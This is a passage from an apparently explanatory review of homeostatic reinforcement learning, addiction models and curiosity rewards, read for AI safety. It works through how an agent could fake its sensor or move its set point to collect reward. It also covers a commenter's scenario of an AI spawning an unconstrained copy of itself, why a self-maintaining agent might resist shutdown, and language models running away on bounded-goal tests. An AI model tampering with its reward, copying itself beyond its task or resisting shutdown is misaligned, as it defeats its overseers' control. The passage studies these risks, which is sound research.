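(D₀ − D₁) + γ(D₁ − D₂) + γ²(D₂ − D₃) + …

Every drive after the first appears twice, once as a loss and then, one step later, as a slightly smaller gain. Collecting the terms gives

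D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …)

The agent cannot change D₀, its starting drive, so it can raise the total reward only by keeping later drives low. The policy that earns the most reward is therefore also the one that stays closest to the set points. Keramati and Gutkin prove this for paths that end at the set point, and it also holds for paths that never end if the drive has an upper limit.

Suppose γ is 0.9 and the agent starts at its set point of 100. If it fasts until its level is 60, it loses 1,600. If it then eats enough to return to 100 one step later, it gains 1,600 × 0.9 = 1,440. It ends up with a net loss of 160, whereas it would have lost nothing by staying at 100.

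The negative reward during the fast is essential. If a programmer set all negative rewards to zero, so that only reductions in drive counted, the same round trip would earn a reward of 1,440, and the agent could repeat it forever. It would earn the most reward by starving itself as far as it safely could before each meal.

Discounting is essential too. Without it (γ = 1), the gains and losses on any round trip cancel, and the agent has no reason to prefer a short path to the set point over one that takes it close to death. Keramati and Gutkin compare this to walking through hills between fixed drop-off and pick-up points. The climbs and descents add up to the same total on every route. If early steps count for more, the walker does best by going down at once and staying in the valley as long as possible.

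A discount factor just below 1 is enough for the proof, but it makes the penalty for neglect very small. At 0.99, a step spent at a drive of 1,600 reduces the total reward by only 16 points. This doesn't affect the choices of an agent with no other source of reward, because the penalties for all its options shrink in the same proportion. But a robot that also earned 20 points per parcel would accept a step of near-starvation to deliver one more.

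Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin (2025), in *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning*, a review of the theory, mention a link to reward shaping. This is a standard technique in which designers add a bonus for progress that cannot change which policy is best. A little algebra shows the connection:

D(t) − D(t+1) = [D(t) − γD(t+1)] − (1 − γ)D(t+1)

The part in square brackets is a shaping bonus, and the rest is a small penalty at every step for distance from the set point. An agent with a homeostatic reward therefore has the same best policy as one that receives only this penalty. The bonus only gives the agent earlier feedback on whether it is getting closer.

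The same formula explains why animals act before a need arises. Suppose a bell warns an animal that it is about to enter a cold room, which will lower its temperature by 2 degrees. If it waits, it is 0 degrees off at first and then 2 degrees off, so the squared deviations add up to 4. If it shivers in advance to warm itself by 1 degree, it is 1 degree too warm and then 1 degree too cold, so they add up to 2. In their 2011 paper, Keramati and Gutkin show that the best response is to make up half of the expected drop in advance, as long as γ is close to but not equal to 1.

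### Bodies that run down by themselves

In the original model, the agent's internal state changes only when the agent does something. An agent that reached its set point could stop there for good, which no animal can do. Laurencon, Ségerie and colleagues (2021), in *Continuous Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning for Self-Regulated Autonomous Agents*, let the body use up its stores all the time. They also replaced separate steps with continuous time. The reward becomes the speed at which the drive is falling, and the total reward from now on is

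V = D(now) + ln(γ) × J

where J is the discounted total of all future drive. The logarithm of γ is negative, so a high reward still means a low future drive. For γ = 0.9 it is about −0.105, close to the −0.1 in the version with steps.

The simulated agent moved around a flat, closed area with food sources in fixed places. Muscle fatigue stopped it first from running and then from walking, and lack of sleep eventually forced it to sleep. The agent knew its drive from the start but had to learn how its body and surroundings responded to its actions. After training, it expected the least future drive in places near whichever resource it lacked.

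A follow-up with two resources, *Continuous Time Continuous Space Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning (CTCS-HRRL)* (Laurencon, Bhargava and colleagues, 2024), gave the agent set points of 1 and 2. The agent was just reaching the first after 6,000 steps and approaching the second after 8,000, and its behaviour had levelled off by 14,000. Early in training, though, both of its stores fell below zero, which would have killed a real animal.

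That failure qualifies a more hopeful result from 2014. Keramati and Gutkin simulated 100,000 agents that started 30 units from their set point and didn't know which actions were harmful. Over 1,500 trials, none strayed more than 61 units. Each step away from the set point brought a punishment, so the agents turned back long before they reached any extreme. But they could also raise or lower their level by one unit at any time. An agent that has to find food before its stores run out can't do this, and the reward alone won't keep it alive while it learns.

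According to Yoshida and colleagues, later versions of the theory work with camera images, with continuous body movements and on a physical robot. They also describe a design by Dulberg and colleagues in which a separate learner handles each need and the learners compete to choose the next action. This seems to help in complex, changing surroundings. Yoshida, Gutkin and their colleagues work on the theory themselves, and their review argues for it. Most of the evidence for artificial agents still comes from simulations.

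### What animals do

In one experiment that Keramati and Gutkin discuss, animals received a daily injection of alcohol, which lowers body temperature, after a distinctive cue. On the first day, their temperature fell markedly in the two hours after the injection, but this drop gradually disappeared over eight days. On the ninth day, the experimenters gave the cue without the alcohol, and the animals' temperature rose above normal. They had learned to warm themselves in advance, as the shivering example predicts.

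In another experiment, published in 1969, McFarland trained thirsty animals to peck a green key for water. The green key then stopped working, and a new yellow key delivered water instead. One group received this water by mouth, and the other received the same amount through a tube into the stomach. The first group soon switched to the yellow key and pecked less as they became less thirsty. The second group never switched, even though the water would have relieved their thirst. In a further test, McFarland varied how much of the water came by each route. The animals stopped once they had received a certain total, whichever way it arrived.

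So the route mattered for learning but not for satiety. Keramati and Gutkin explain this by assuming that animals do not wait for their bodies to absorb what they swallow. They estimate its effect from taste and other sensations, and this estimate determines the reward:

r = D(H) − D(H + K̂)

Here H is the present internal state and K̂ is the effect the animal expects based on taste. The true effect, K, determines what happens to the body. The animal doesn't taste water that goes straight into its stomach, so K̂ is zero and the animal gets no reward, even though the water quenches its thirst.

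This assumption also solves Hull's problem with food delivered into the veins. It fits the timing of dopamine, a chemical the brain uses in learning from reward. Dopamine cells respond to unexpected food at once, long before digestion could reduce any need. But taste can't fully explain the reward. Yoshida and colleagues highlight a 2022 study in which mice learned to prefer fluids that rehydrated the body better, so later effects must somehow correct the first estimate.

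The theory's strength is that it explains all of this with few assumptions. The simulations' match with the data is weaker evidence, because Keramati and Gutkin knew most of the results in advance and could choose constants to fit them. They also limit the theory to rewards that affect a variable the body regulates, so it does not yet cover the pleasure of company or novelty.

### Sweeteners, rich food and cocaine

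Saccharin reliably makes the estimate wrong because it tastes sweet but contains no energy, so K̂ is positive while K is zero. Suppose a hungry animal at 60 expects 20 units from each sip. Real food would reduce its hunger, and with it the reward for eating more, but saccharin leaves its level at 60, so every sip earns 1,200. This is a natural case of input tampering, because the taste is misleading. Keramati and Gutkin state that their proof no longer applies once the estimate is biased.

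Rich food is a milder case. Keramati and Gutkin represent food full of fat, sugar or salt by adding a fixed bonus, T, to the reward for eating it. When the drive is a squared distance, the bonus has exactly the same effect as raising the set point by T/(2K), where K is the portion size. With portions of 20 units and a bonus of 400, the animal behaves as though its set point were 110 instead of 100, or as though its sensor read 10 units too low. An observer who saw only the overeating could not tell whether the reading was false, which corresponds to input tampering, or the target had shifted, which corresponds to reward-function tampering.

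In *Cocaine addiction as a homeostatic reinforcement learning disorder*, Keramati, Durand and colleagues (2017) propose that cocaine directly raises an internal variable that the brain normally regulates, probably one connected with dopamine, and that the brain treats this rise as the relief of a need. With long use, the variable's set point gradually rises, so the animal has to take the drug more often to stay near it.

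They started from experiments in which rats could press a lever for cocaine. Rats with one hour of access a day took a low, stable amount. Among rats with six hours, intake climbed over the days to 200 percent above the first group's. In the model, the set point rises a little during each session and recovers afterwards. It recovers fully in the 23 hours after a one-hour session, but not in the 18 hours after a six-hour session.

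Keramati and colleagues also tested a new prediction on 21 rats. After an hour, they cut the dose per injection from 1 milligram to 0.125 without signalling the change. Under earlier theories, a rat takes more whenever its level falls below a threshold, so it should have settled into a faster rhythm. If the rat tries to keep its level centred on a set point, it should wait as long as usual, find that the smaller dose leaves it short, and make up the difference in a quick burst. The first two gaps between injections after the cut were shorter than the later ones, as the set-point account predicts.

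The claim that a rising set point drives addiction is more doubtful. In its favor, *The dark side of emotion* describes rats with six-hour access to cocaine whose reward thresholds, the amount of electrical brain stimulation they needed to find it rewarding, rose before their intake did. But Ramborger, Mosquera and colleagues (2026), in *Incentive salience, not psychomotor sensitization or tolerance, drives escalation of cocaine self-administration*, found that rats took more because they wanted the drug more, not because they had become tolerant to it. This result counts against set-point theories, which explain tolerance by a raised set point.

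*Addiction as a computational process gone awry* (2004) gives a rival account of where cocaine enters the process. In this account, the drug adds dopamine to the error signal that drives learning, and no amount of learning can cancel it out. That would be closer to setting the reward signal directly than to deceiving a sensor. On either account, the drug produces a learning signal that does not depend on any benefit to the body.

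### Faking the sensor or moving the set point

An artificial agent might be able to reach the sensor or the set point itself. Suppose such an agent has an energy level of 60 and a set point of 100, and its body uses energy all the time. The formula gives these results:

| What the agent does | Reward at once | Reward later | True energy level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eats 40 units | 1,600 | Losses between meals, gains at meals | Stays near 100 if it keeps eating |
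| Fixes the sensor's reading at 100 | 1,600 | 0 | Falls until the agent stops working |
| Keeps moving the set point to its present level | 1,600 | 0 | Falls until the agent stops working |
| Consumes something that only tastes like 20 units of food | 1,200 | At least 1,200 each time it repeats this | Falls until the agent stops working |

The first three rows follow from the equation that ruled out deliberate starvation. The total reward can never exceed the drive at the start, which is 1,600 here. An agent that fixes its sensor reading at the target level collects all of it immediately. An agent that leaves the sensor alone earns less, because its level keeps dropping between meals. Tampering is therefore the better policy for any agent that can do it, but the gain is limited, and tampering again earns nothing more.

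A reward based on expected effects has no such limit, because no later measurement cancels a false gain. Designers could avoid that problem by rewarding only measured changes, but feedback would then be slower, which is presumably why animals rely on taste.

The set point needs particular care, because how much damage the agent can do depends on a small programming choice. In the table, the program stores the old drive and subtracts the new one from it. Suppose it instead recalculates both drives with the latest set point. Moving the set point then earns nothing by itself, but the agent can still exploit it. With the set point at 100, the agent eats until its level rises from 60 to 80 and earns 1,200. It moves the set point to 60, lets its level sink back to 60 and earns another 400. Then it restores the set point to 100 and starts again. Each round earns 1,600 before discounting, even though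 the agent is never properly fed. If the program had stored the old drive, restoring the set point would have given a reward of −1,600, cancelling the gain.

Current-reward-function optimization removes an agent's motive for moving its set point, but the agent may still tamper with its sensor. Keramati and Gutkin assume in their proof that the set point is fixed and the sensor is noiseless, but a tampering agent would change the set point or the sensor. They call both assumptions simplifications and suggest that a set point that shifts with experience might help explain addiction and obesity.

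An animal's survival depends on staying near its set points, a safeguard that the formula leaves out. *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (2025), which extends the theory to agents that sense a partner's needs, describes set points as "fundamental to the viability and functionality of the agent". An animal that lived on saccharin would starve, so natural selection works against animals that are too easily fooled. A robot with a frozen battery gauge also stops when its battery runs out, but its recorded reward never falls, so nothing in its training teaches it to leave the gauge alone.

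Locking the set point is a reasonable precaution for a battery or a motor, where engineers know the right value. Locking set points is harder if the agent is supposed to form new goals. Juechems and Summerfield, in *Where does value come from?*, argue that people treat learned goals as set points too. Their examples include taxi drivers who go home once they have earned a certain sum, even on days when customers are plentiful. They admit they do not know how people arrive at such targets, and think the process is partly arbitrary. An agent that did the same would need permission to change its own set points, and it could then lower a target instead of reaching it, which is usually easier.

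## Whether bounded needs make an agent safer

A set point limits how much of anything an agent has reason to seek. Some writers on AI safety consider this the best argument for rewards modelled on bodily needs.

### Why "enough" looks safer than "more"

When food is plentiful, an agent that earns a fixed reward for every meal will keep eating until it harms itself. Animals mostly avoid this through negative feedback, in which each further portion is less rewarding. This doesn't always work, as obesity shows, but hardly anyone harms themselves by drinking too much water.

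Pihlakas (2025), in *Why modelling multi-objective homeostasis is essential for AI alignment*, proposes building AI systems in the same way, with several needs that each have a target. A simple version of the reward is

R = −[w₁(target₁ − actual₁)² + w₂(target₂ − actual₂)² + …]

where the weights w₁, w₂ and so on reflect how important each need is. The squares make the agent balance its needs. With equal weights of 1, being 10 units short of water costs 100 points, while being 5 units short of both water and food costs only 50. Eating twice as much as necessary can't make up for a lack of water, because the surplus food brings a penalty of its own.

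Pihlakas expects an agent with bounded needs to rest once it has met its targets. Asked for 100 paperclips, it would make about 100 and stop, whereas an agent rewarded for every paperclip would have no reason to stop. He also expects it to accept new targets fairly easily, since an agent at rest has little to protect. He would even limit safety rules, because an agent with an unlimited demand for safety might use all its resources checking that it had never done any harm.

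This case combines two claims. One is that the target should be bounded, and the other is that it should concern the agent's own body. A designer can have either without the other:

| | Concerns the outside world | Concerns the agent's own body |
|---|---|---|
| Bounded | Keep 100 paperclips in the bin | Keep the battery between 20 and 80 percent |
| Unbounded | Make as many paperclips as possible | Store as much energy as possible |

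Pihlakas's example, a target of 100 paperclips, is external to the agent. If the safety benefit comes from the limit alone, designers can get it without giving the agent any bodily needs.

### What a limit leaves open

A homeostatic reward can be written as a fixed function r(x, u), where x is the outside situation and u is the agent's internal state, such as its battery level. The reward for a given x changes with the agent's needs, but the function stays the same, and the agent maximizes it like any other. The agent therefore still has a fixed goal that it could pursue to extremes, and any safety benefit must come from the negative feedback, which makes each further unit of what the agent needs worth less.

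Negative feedback limits the quantity the agent seeks, but not the effort it puts into making sure of that quantity. With a squared penalty, this follows from a standard identity. If x is the uncertain level of some variable, the average penalty is

E[(x − target)²] = (E[x] − target)² + Var(x)

where Var(x), the variance, measures how much the level fluctuates. Suppose a robot's battery averages exactly its target of 50 percent but typically strays 4 points to either side, which gives a variance of 16. Halving the fluctuations reduces the average penalty from 16 to 4, and halving them again reduces it to 1. The gains shrink but never reach zero. A robot with other work to do will stop improving at some point, but one with nothing else to do will stop only if effort has a cost. Replacing the exact target with a permitted range helps, because the robot then gains nothing from small corrections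 inside the range. It can still gain by making certain that it never leaves the range.

A commenter on Pihlakas's essay argues that penalizing effort may not be enough either. The commenter's example is an AI whose goal is to have exactly 100 paperclips in a bin, and which is lazy in that every thought and action is slightly unpleasant to it. Building a fortress around the bin would be too much work for this AI, but it could easily rent a server and start a copy of itself without the laziness, and the copy could build the fortress. The commenter argues that giving the AI other needs wouldn't change this, because it could meet them while the copy works.

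Pihlakas agrees that this could happen and says that homeostasis is necessary for safety but not sufficient. He argues that a properly built agent would count any damage its copy did to the agent's other needs, and that a sensible copy would stop building walls when further work was no longer worth the resources. This reply is fair, but it works only if the designers included a need for everything the fortress might damage. He also concedes that some goals that serve other goals, such as saving money or guarding against future risks, have no natural limit.

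### Do trained agents learn to stop?

Even if a bounded reward favours moderate behaviour, training may not produce it. Pihlakas (2024) tested this in *From Homeostasis to Resource Sharing*, using a gridworld with 5 × 5 usable tiles. In one task, the agent collects as much food as it can. In the homeostatic version, it can sense how full it is and loses points for having too little or too much food. Another version adds drink as a second need.

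Three standard learning algorithms, DQN, PPO and A2C, each trained for about a million steps, with three network designs per algorithm and 100 fresh starts per design. The language model GPT-4o mini had a single trial in which it learned only from the text of its earlier steps. For comparison, Pihlakas also ran an agent that moved at random and one that followed handwritten rules. These are the average scores when the layout of the grid changed between training and testing, with the best design for each algorithm:

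| Agent | Unlimited food | Food with a limit | Food and drink with limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.85 | −90.75 | −181.76 |
| DQN | 19.88 | −90.68 | −182.10 |
| PPO | 9.46 | −92.28 | −184.48 |
| A2C | 0.62 | −92.29 | −184.54 |
| GPT-4o mini | 19.95 | −92.75 | −185.50 |
| Handwritten rules | 19.90 | 8.20 | 16.12 |

DQN and the language model collected unlimited food almost perfectly, but on both homeostatic tasks every learning agent did about as badly as the random one. The handwritten rules show that the tasks are solvable. Keeping the layout fixed helped only a little, raising the best DQN score with one need to −72.91. In other experiments with DQN, Pihlakas saw agents that performed well in 95 percent of trials but failed badly in the other 5 percent, and a short test might not reveal those failures.

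These scores are evidence that standard methods don't easily learn moderation from a bounded reward. We can't tell from an average score whether an agent starved or overate, so the scores are not evidence of runaway behaviour. Longer training or a better-tuned algorithm might also greatly improve them.

*BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) removed the map and looked at individual steps. It tested two language models from 2024, GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, in 10 trials of 100 steps each. At every step, the model received the current levels and its latest reward, then replied with the amounts to consume. Between steps, random changes pushed the levels up or down.

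Both models mostly kept the level near its target when they had one need to regulate, but with two they often began well and then failed badly. In one trial, GPT-4o mini kept both levels close to their targets of 100 for about 40 steps, then began to consume too much of the second resource and finished 227 units above the target. In another, it consumed 15 units, then 20, then 25, and kept increasing the amount, with a few interruptions, until it consumed 325 units in a single step. It finished 10,978 units above the target, although its reward penalized every excess.

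In a separate task, two resources had no limit but gave diminishing returns, so collecting some of each earned the most. Claude 3.5 Haiku soon collected only the first and ended with 1,076 units of it and 154 of the other. Telling the models to keep a balance helped, but some trials still failed. *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes* (Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta) reports that models that went wrong in these tasks usually did not recover.

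Pihlakas and Kuriakose think the models may fall back on maximizing a single quantity, perhaps because their training simply added different rewards together. They also suggest that the models may be continuing the pattern of their own recent actions. The steady increase by fives looks at least as much like a repeated pattern as an attempt to get more of the resource.

The two models only read these rewards and were not trained on them, so the experiment tests whether a language model can follow a bounded goal, not whether training on a bounded reward would make it moderate. Pihlakas and Kuriakose chose their examples to illustrate failures and give no overall failure rate. Far more capable models have since appeared.

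### Whether an agent with bodily needs resists shutdown

Unlike the paperclip target, a reward for the agent's own upkeep may give the agent a reason to stay on, because it can't look after itself once it is switched off. How strong that reason is depends on how the designers score the time after shutdown.

The delivery robot earns one point for every minute its battery stays between 20 and 80 percent. With a discount factor of 0.99 per minute, a robot that expects to stay in this range forever values its future at 100 points, and it would lose all of them if it were shut down. The target is bounded, but the robot still gains from every extra minute it stays within the range.

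Keramati and Gutkin define reward as a fall in drive, which gives a different result. An agent already at its set point can't earn a positive total from then on, because its drive can only rise and come back down. If rewards stop at shutdown, this agent loses nothing by being off. A hungry agent would still have an incentive to avoid shutdown, since it would miss the reward for its next meal. So would an agent whose program kept counting the drive in storage, where the drive would rise as the battery drained.

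Designers who want a robot to protect itself might add a reward for every moment it runs or a penalty for stopping, which would make it similar to Ring and Orseau's survival agent. Pihlakas's essay claims that homeostatic agents are easy to interrupt. This is plausible when an agent has finished an external task, but for bodily needs it depends on how the reward scores running and stopping. He also suggests giving the agent a need to be agreeable and to avoid harming its operators, which is again an external target. His gridworld work lists testing whether agents accept changed objectives as a future plan.

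### Could a mortal agent learn to care?

Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* that vulnerability could make agents safer. They want agents whose sensors, motors and decision-making can all be damaged, and that can reach states they can't recover from. Such an agent has to maintain itself, and over a long period it does this best by keeping many options open.

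They measure these options by empowerment, which is roughly the amount of influence an agent's actions have over what happens next. In its basic form, it is the largest value the agent can achieve for

I(S; A) = H(S) − H(S | A)

where S is the future state, A is the action, and H measures uncertainty in bits. An agent with four actions that reliably lead to four different states has an empowerment of 2 bits. A dead agent has none, because nothing it does makes a difference.

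The argument then extends self-preservation to care for others. Other agents can increase or reduce an agent's options, so it benefits from keeping useful partners healthy. An agent that can't fully control even its own body may also come to treat reliable partners as part of itself. Christov-Moore and colleagues expect it to be cautious about irreversible actions too, so it would treat breaking a glass jar very differently from taking off the lid.

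They acknowledge that an agent with a drive to persist "might resist shutdown or correction", but think powerful agents with no stake in the world may be more dangerous. The weak point in their argument is the step from finding people useful to caring about them. It holds only while the agent depends on others, and a sufficiently capable agent may not need people. Empowerment also has no set point, so an agent that seeks ever more influence to secure a bounded need has acquired an unbounded goal, which an off switch directly threatens.

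### Sharing a partner's needs

The experiments in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* test how an agent with bodily needs comes to help another. In the simplest, one agent, the possessor, has food and can either eat it or pass it to a partner who can do nothing. Each has high or low energy. High energy becomes low with a probability of 10 percent per step, and only food restores it. The researchers compared four arrangements:

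- The possessor senses only its own energy.
- It also senses its partner's energy, but this has no effect on its reward.
- It can't sense its partner's energy, but the partner's drive counts towards its own.
- It senses its partner's energy, and the partner's drive counts.

Where the partner's drive counts, the possessor's total drive is

D = D(possessor) + 0.5 × D(partner)

Low energy adds about 2.94 to an agent's drive, so feeding a hungry partner reduces the total drive by 1.47, looking one step ahead. If the agent holding the food is well fed, skipping a meal adds only about 0.29 on average, because its own energy has a 10 percent chance of falling. It therefore does better by feeding its partner. If both are hungry, it reduces the total more by eating first.

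Over 20 training runs, agents holding food rarely passed it to their partner unless the partner's drive counted towards their own. Without this shared drive, sensing the partner's hunger made no difference. Agents with a shared drive that couldn't sense the partner's hunger passed food often and indiscriminately, while those that could sense it passed food more selectively, when the partner was hungry.

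The pattern held when the agent with the food had to carry it along a row of five positions, and again in an open field where both agents could move. In the field, either agent could have an accident and be unable to move until the other fed it. Each therefore had a selfish reason to keep the other alive, yet without the shared drive they did not learn to help. This counts somewhat against the idea that agents will come to care for others who are useful to them. But the test was mild, because an agent had only about a 5 percent chance of an accident within a hundred steps, and the discount factor of 0.99 gave little weight to rewards much further away than that.

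Real agents can't read each other's internal states directly, so the researchers also gave each agent an outward "expression", a set of five numbers produced from its energy level by a fixed network. Both agents had the same network. The possessor learned to work backwards from its own expression to its own energy, then applied this decoder to its partner. These are the average numbers of steps in the row world before either agent's energy left the safe range:

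| What the possessor has | Trained decoder | Untrained decoder |
|---|---|---|
| An estimate of the partner's energy | 342 | 295 |
| A shared drive | 2,147 | 1,628 |
| Both | 2,812 | 1,182 |

The results with a shared drive varied widely between runs, especially with an untrained decoder. The researchers put the partner's needs into the reward, so it is not very surprising that the shared drive produces helping. It is more informative that knowing those needs was not enough to make an agent help.

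Coupling also gives an agent more places to tamper. Its reward now depends on a second chain:

partner's energy → partner's expression → decoder → estimated drive → reward

The simulated agents could not interfere with these links, but a more capable agent might change its partner's expression without feeding it. If the partner is a person, the agent gains from making that person look content, whether or not they are. The agent might also avoid looking at its partner, if the program treats a missing reading as a satisfied need, or set the weight of 0.5 to zero. The partner could exaggerate its hunger to get more food. An agent that fakes its own energy reading still has a reason to help, though, because its partner's hunger continues to count.

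### Would real needs prevent reward hacking?

*On the possibility of deep alignment* (Kiefer, 2025) traces reward hacking to a lack of genuine motivation. A capable system trained by reinforcement learning will raise its encoded reward in any way it can find, because it has no reason to do anything else. People can also pursue pleasure at the expense of their health, but they can have other reasons to stop.

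Kiefer grants that a "paperclip stabilizer" is perhaps less threatening than a paperclip maximizer, but he doesn't think a homeostatic formula solves the problem. Digital computers suppress random variation in their hardware as noise, whereas in a living thing, he argues, that variation helps to produce its beliefs and desires. On his account, genuine motivation would need hardware whose physical activity directly carries out the agent's thinking, so a reward based on battery level would not give an ordinary robot genuine motivation.

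The argument is philosophical, and it is hard to square with the behavior of rats, which have real needs and still press levers for cocaine. Kiefer also counts the ability to change one's own set points, for instance through new habits, as a mark of living agency. If a designer relies on a fixed set point, an agent with that ability could tamper with its reward function.

Kiefer worries that advanced AI without feelings might replace living things that have them. Building agents with genuine needs would create a different moral problem. Christov-Moore and colleagues expect a mortal agent to register threats to its survival as negative valence, and as stress when it can't resolve them. If the agent felt those states, leaving its needs unmet would harm it.

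## Curiosity as a reward

Engineers use curiosity rewards to keep an agent trying new things when no other reward is in reach, whereas an agent with bodily needs can rest once it has met them. In many tasks, an agent gets no reward until it has taken hundreds of correct steps, which it will hardly ever find by chance. A curiosity reward gives it something to learn from in the meantime.

### Turning surprise into reward

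A curious agent needs a model of its surroundings, which is a program that predicts what will follow an action. Each step then goes like this:

1. The agent chooses an action, and the model predicts the next observation.
2. The agent acts and observes what really happens.
3. The agent receives a reward equal to the size of the model's error.
4. The model trains on the new observation, so its next prediction should be better.

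If the program measures the error by its square, the reward is

r = |predicted − observed|²

Suppose the delivery robot drives onto gravel for the first time. The model predicts that it will move 10 centimetres, but it moves only 7, which gives a reward of 9. Training changes the prediction to 8, so a second attempt earns 1. Once the model predicts 7, the robot earns nothing by driving on the gravel and has to look elsewhere for reward.

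Many designs instead use the surprise, −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to what happened, so less likely events produce more reward. Either way, the reward depends on an internal variable, how badly the model predicts events, but the robot normally has to explore its surroundings to find events that the model predicts badly.

### The noisy television

Jürgen Schmidhuber, who proposed a reward of this kind around 1990, also described its best-known failure. An agent watching television static can never predict the next picture, so it can collect reward forever without learning anything.

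Elmoznino, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026), in *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?*, prove that for an ideal learner the average surprise has two parts:

average surprise = I(s; θ | h) + H(s | h, θ)

Here s is the next observation, h is everything the agent has seen so far, and θ stands for the unknown facts about how the world works. The first term is the information the observation gives about θ. The second is the randomness that would remain even for someone who knew θ. A designer wants to reward the first term, but a surprise reward includes both.

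In a simple example, an agent can either watch a screen showing fair coin flips or walk down a corridor where a green light always comes on at the end. It knows that the coin is fair, but it doesn't know that the light is always green and at first considers green and red equally likely. After n green lights, it gives green a probability of (n + 1)/(n + 2), following a standard rule for learning from repeated trials. Surprise is measured in bits, so an event with a probability of one half has a surprise of 1 bit.

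Schmidhuber's solution was to reward learning progress, which is the improvement in the model's predictions. Elmoznino and colleagues write it as

r = log p_after(s) − log p_before(s)

where p_before and p_after are the probabilities that the model gives to the observation before and after learning from it. The two rewards compare as follows:

| Visit | Surprise, corridor | Surprise, screen | Progress, corridor | Progress, screen |
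|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.42 | 0 |
| 2nd | 0.58 | 1.00 | 0.17 | 0 |
| 3rd | 0.42 | 1.00 | 0.09 | 0 |
| 10th | 0.14 | 1.00 | 0.01 | 0 |

Over ten visits, an agent rewarded for surprise gets about 3.5 bits in the corridor and 10 at the screen, so it stays at the screen. An agent rewarded for progress walks down the corridor until there is almost nothing left to learn, and gets no reward for watching the screen. Schmidhuber's *Driven by Compression Progress* (2008) describes interestingness as this rate of progress, the steepness of the learning curve. Pierre-Yves Oudeyer and Frédéric Kaplan developed the same idea in robotics.

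### Why progress is hard to measure

The example relies on the agent knowing that the coin is fair. If it has to learn this by the same rule, each flip shifts its estimate towards the side that just came up, which looks like progress. After five heads and five tails, the next flip earns a reward of 0.11 bits, about ten times as much as another walk down the corridor. The reward shrinks with further flips, but a large neural network can memorize a lot of static, and its predictions of pictures it has just seen will improve even though it has learned nothing about the next picture.

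Computation is another obstacle, because the program has to update the model after every observation and then test it again. Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues wrote in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* (2017) that nobody knew a computationally feasible way to do this.

Elmoznino and colleagues tried to reduce the computation needed by using a sequence model that learns from whatever is in its input, without retraining. Their reward measures how much including the current observation in that input improves the model's predictions of later ones. This avoids testing the model on what it has just seen, but introduces a different error. If a random picture stays on the screen for two steps, seeing it at the first step helps the model predict the second, so the picture earns reward without revealing anything lasting about the world.

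They prove that no reward computed from a finite number of such predictions matches the true information gain in every environment. But their reward approaches the true gain over long sequences if the result of an action does not depend on the current state, as when a scientist chooses which of several independent measurements to make.

### Predicting only what matters

Since progress was hard to measure, Pathak and colleagues kept prediction error as the reward but changed what the agent had to predict. In their example, an agent watching leaves move in a breeze can't predict where each leaf will be, but it doesn't need to, because the leaves neither respond to it nor affect it.

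They trained one network to look at two successive images and work out which action the agent had taken in between. To do this, the network has to represent whatever the agent's actions change, but it has no reason to represent the leaves. A second network predicts these features, written φ, for the next image. The reward is

r = (η/2) × |φ_predicted − φ_observed|²

where η sets the scale.

They tested this in a 3D maze from the game *Doom*, with a single reward at the end. When the agents started about 350 steps from the goal, the one without curiosity never reached it, and neither did the one whose curiosity was based on raw pixels. The agent whose curiosity was based on learned features achieved a perfect score in 66 percent of runs. In an easier version, they replaced 40 percent of the image with static. The agent with learned features still achieved a perfect score, while the pixel-based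 agent did much worse.

The method protects against noise the agent can't influence, but the agent may still be attracted to noise it can switch on. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) put a television in a maze and gave the agent an action that changed the channel at random. Agents learned far more slowly, although some eventually reached the goal consistently.

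### Playing without a score

The same study tested curiosity as the only reward in 54 environments, including 48 Atari games. The agents never saw the score or a signal that the game had ended. They scored higher than random play in about 75 percent of the Atari games with features learned by Pathak's method, and in 70 percent with features from a random, untrained network. An agent in *Super Mario Bros.* discovered 11 levels. When curiosity-driven agents controlled both players in *Pong*, the rallies became so long that the emulator broke.

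Burda and colleagues suggest that this worked because game designers reward progress with new sights. In *Breakout*, for example, breaking bricks scores points and also produces patterns the agent has not seen before. In a few games, such as *Atlantis* and *Ice Hockey*, curious agents could do worse than random ones. The results are therefore good evidence that curiosity can produce skilled behaviour, but weaker evidence that it will produce the behaviour a designer wants in environments that nobody designed for exploration.

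Later that year, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, introduced a simpler prediction task. A network with fixed random weights turns each observation into a list of numbers. A second network learns to copy those numbers, and its error is the reward:

r = |copy(x) − target(x)|²

The error is usually large for unfamiliar observations and falls as they become familiar. The same picture always produces the same target, so the second network doesn't have to predict the coin flip. After enough visits to the screen, it can copy the target for both heads and tails, and the reward disappears. A screen that never repeats a picture could still be a problem, because every picture would be unfamiliar.

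They compared average scores in *Montezuma's Revenge*, a game in which a player has to collect keys and avoid traps:

| Player | Average score |
|---|---|
| Agent with random network distillation | 8,152 |
| Average human | 4,753 |
| Agent without a curiosity reward | 2,497 |
| Agent rewarded for errors in predicting the next observation | 400 |

The last agent had found the equivalent of a noisy television inside the game. The game sometimes repeated the agent's previous action at random, so an agent at the boundary between two rooms couldn't predict whether its next step would take it across. The agent learned to go back and forth between the rooms.

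*BYOL-Explore* (2022) later outperformed both random network distillation and Pathak's method on the ten Atari games that are hardest to explore. Distillation is still popular because it is simple, but *Exploration by Random Distribution Distillation* (2025) points out that its reward doesn't measure anything clear, such as a count of visits, or decline at a well-defined rate. *Deep Epistemic Value Functions for Optimistic Exploration* (2026) attributes distillation's success to agents learning which states lead to more novelty later, and finds that small choices in the set-up can matter a lot. Designers will therefore find it hard to predict how long a new place will keep rewarding the agent.

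### Avoiding surprise and the dark room

A designer can also reverse the sign and reward an agent for avoiding surprise:

r = log p(observation)

The reward is at most 0, which the agent gets when it predicts an observation with certainty. On a busy street, where each observation carries perhaps 3 bits of surprise, the agent loses 3 points per step. In a dark, silent room it soon loses almost nothing, so its best plan is to find such a room and stay there. Ring and Orseau's prediction seeker would not need to find a room, because it uses the delusion box to make its own observations predictable.

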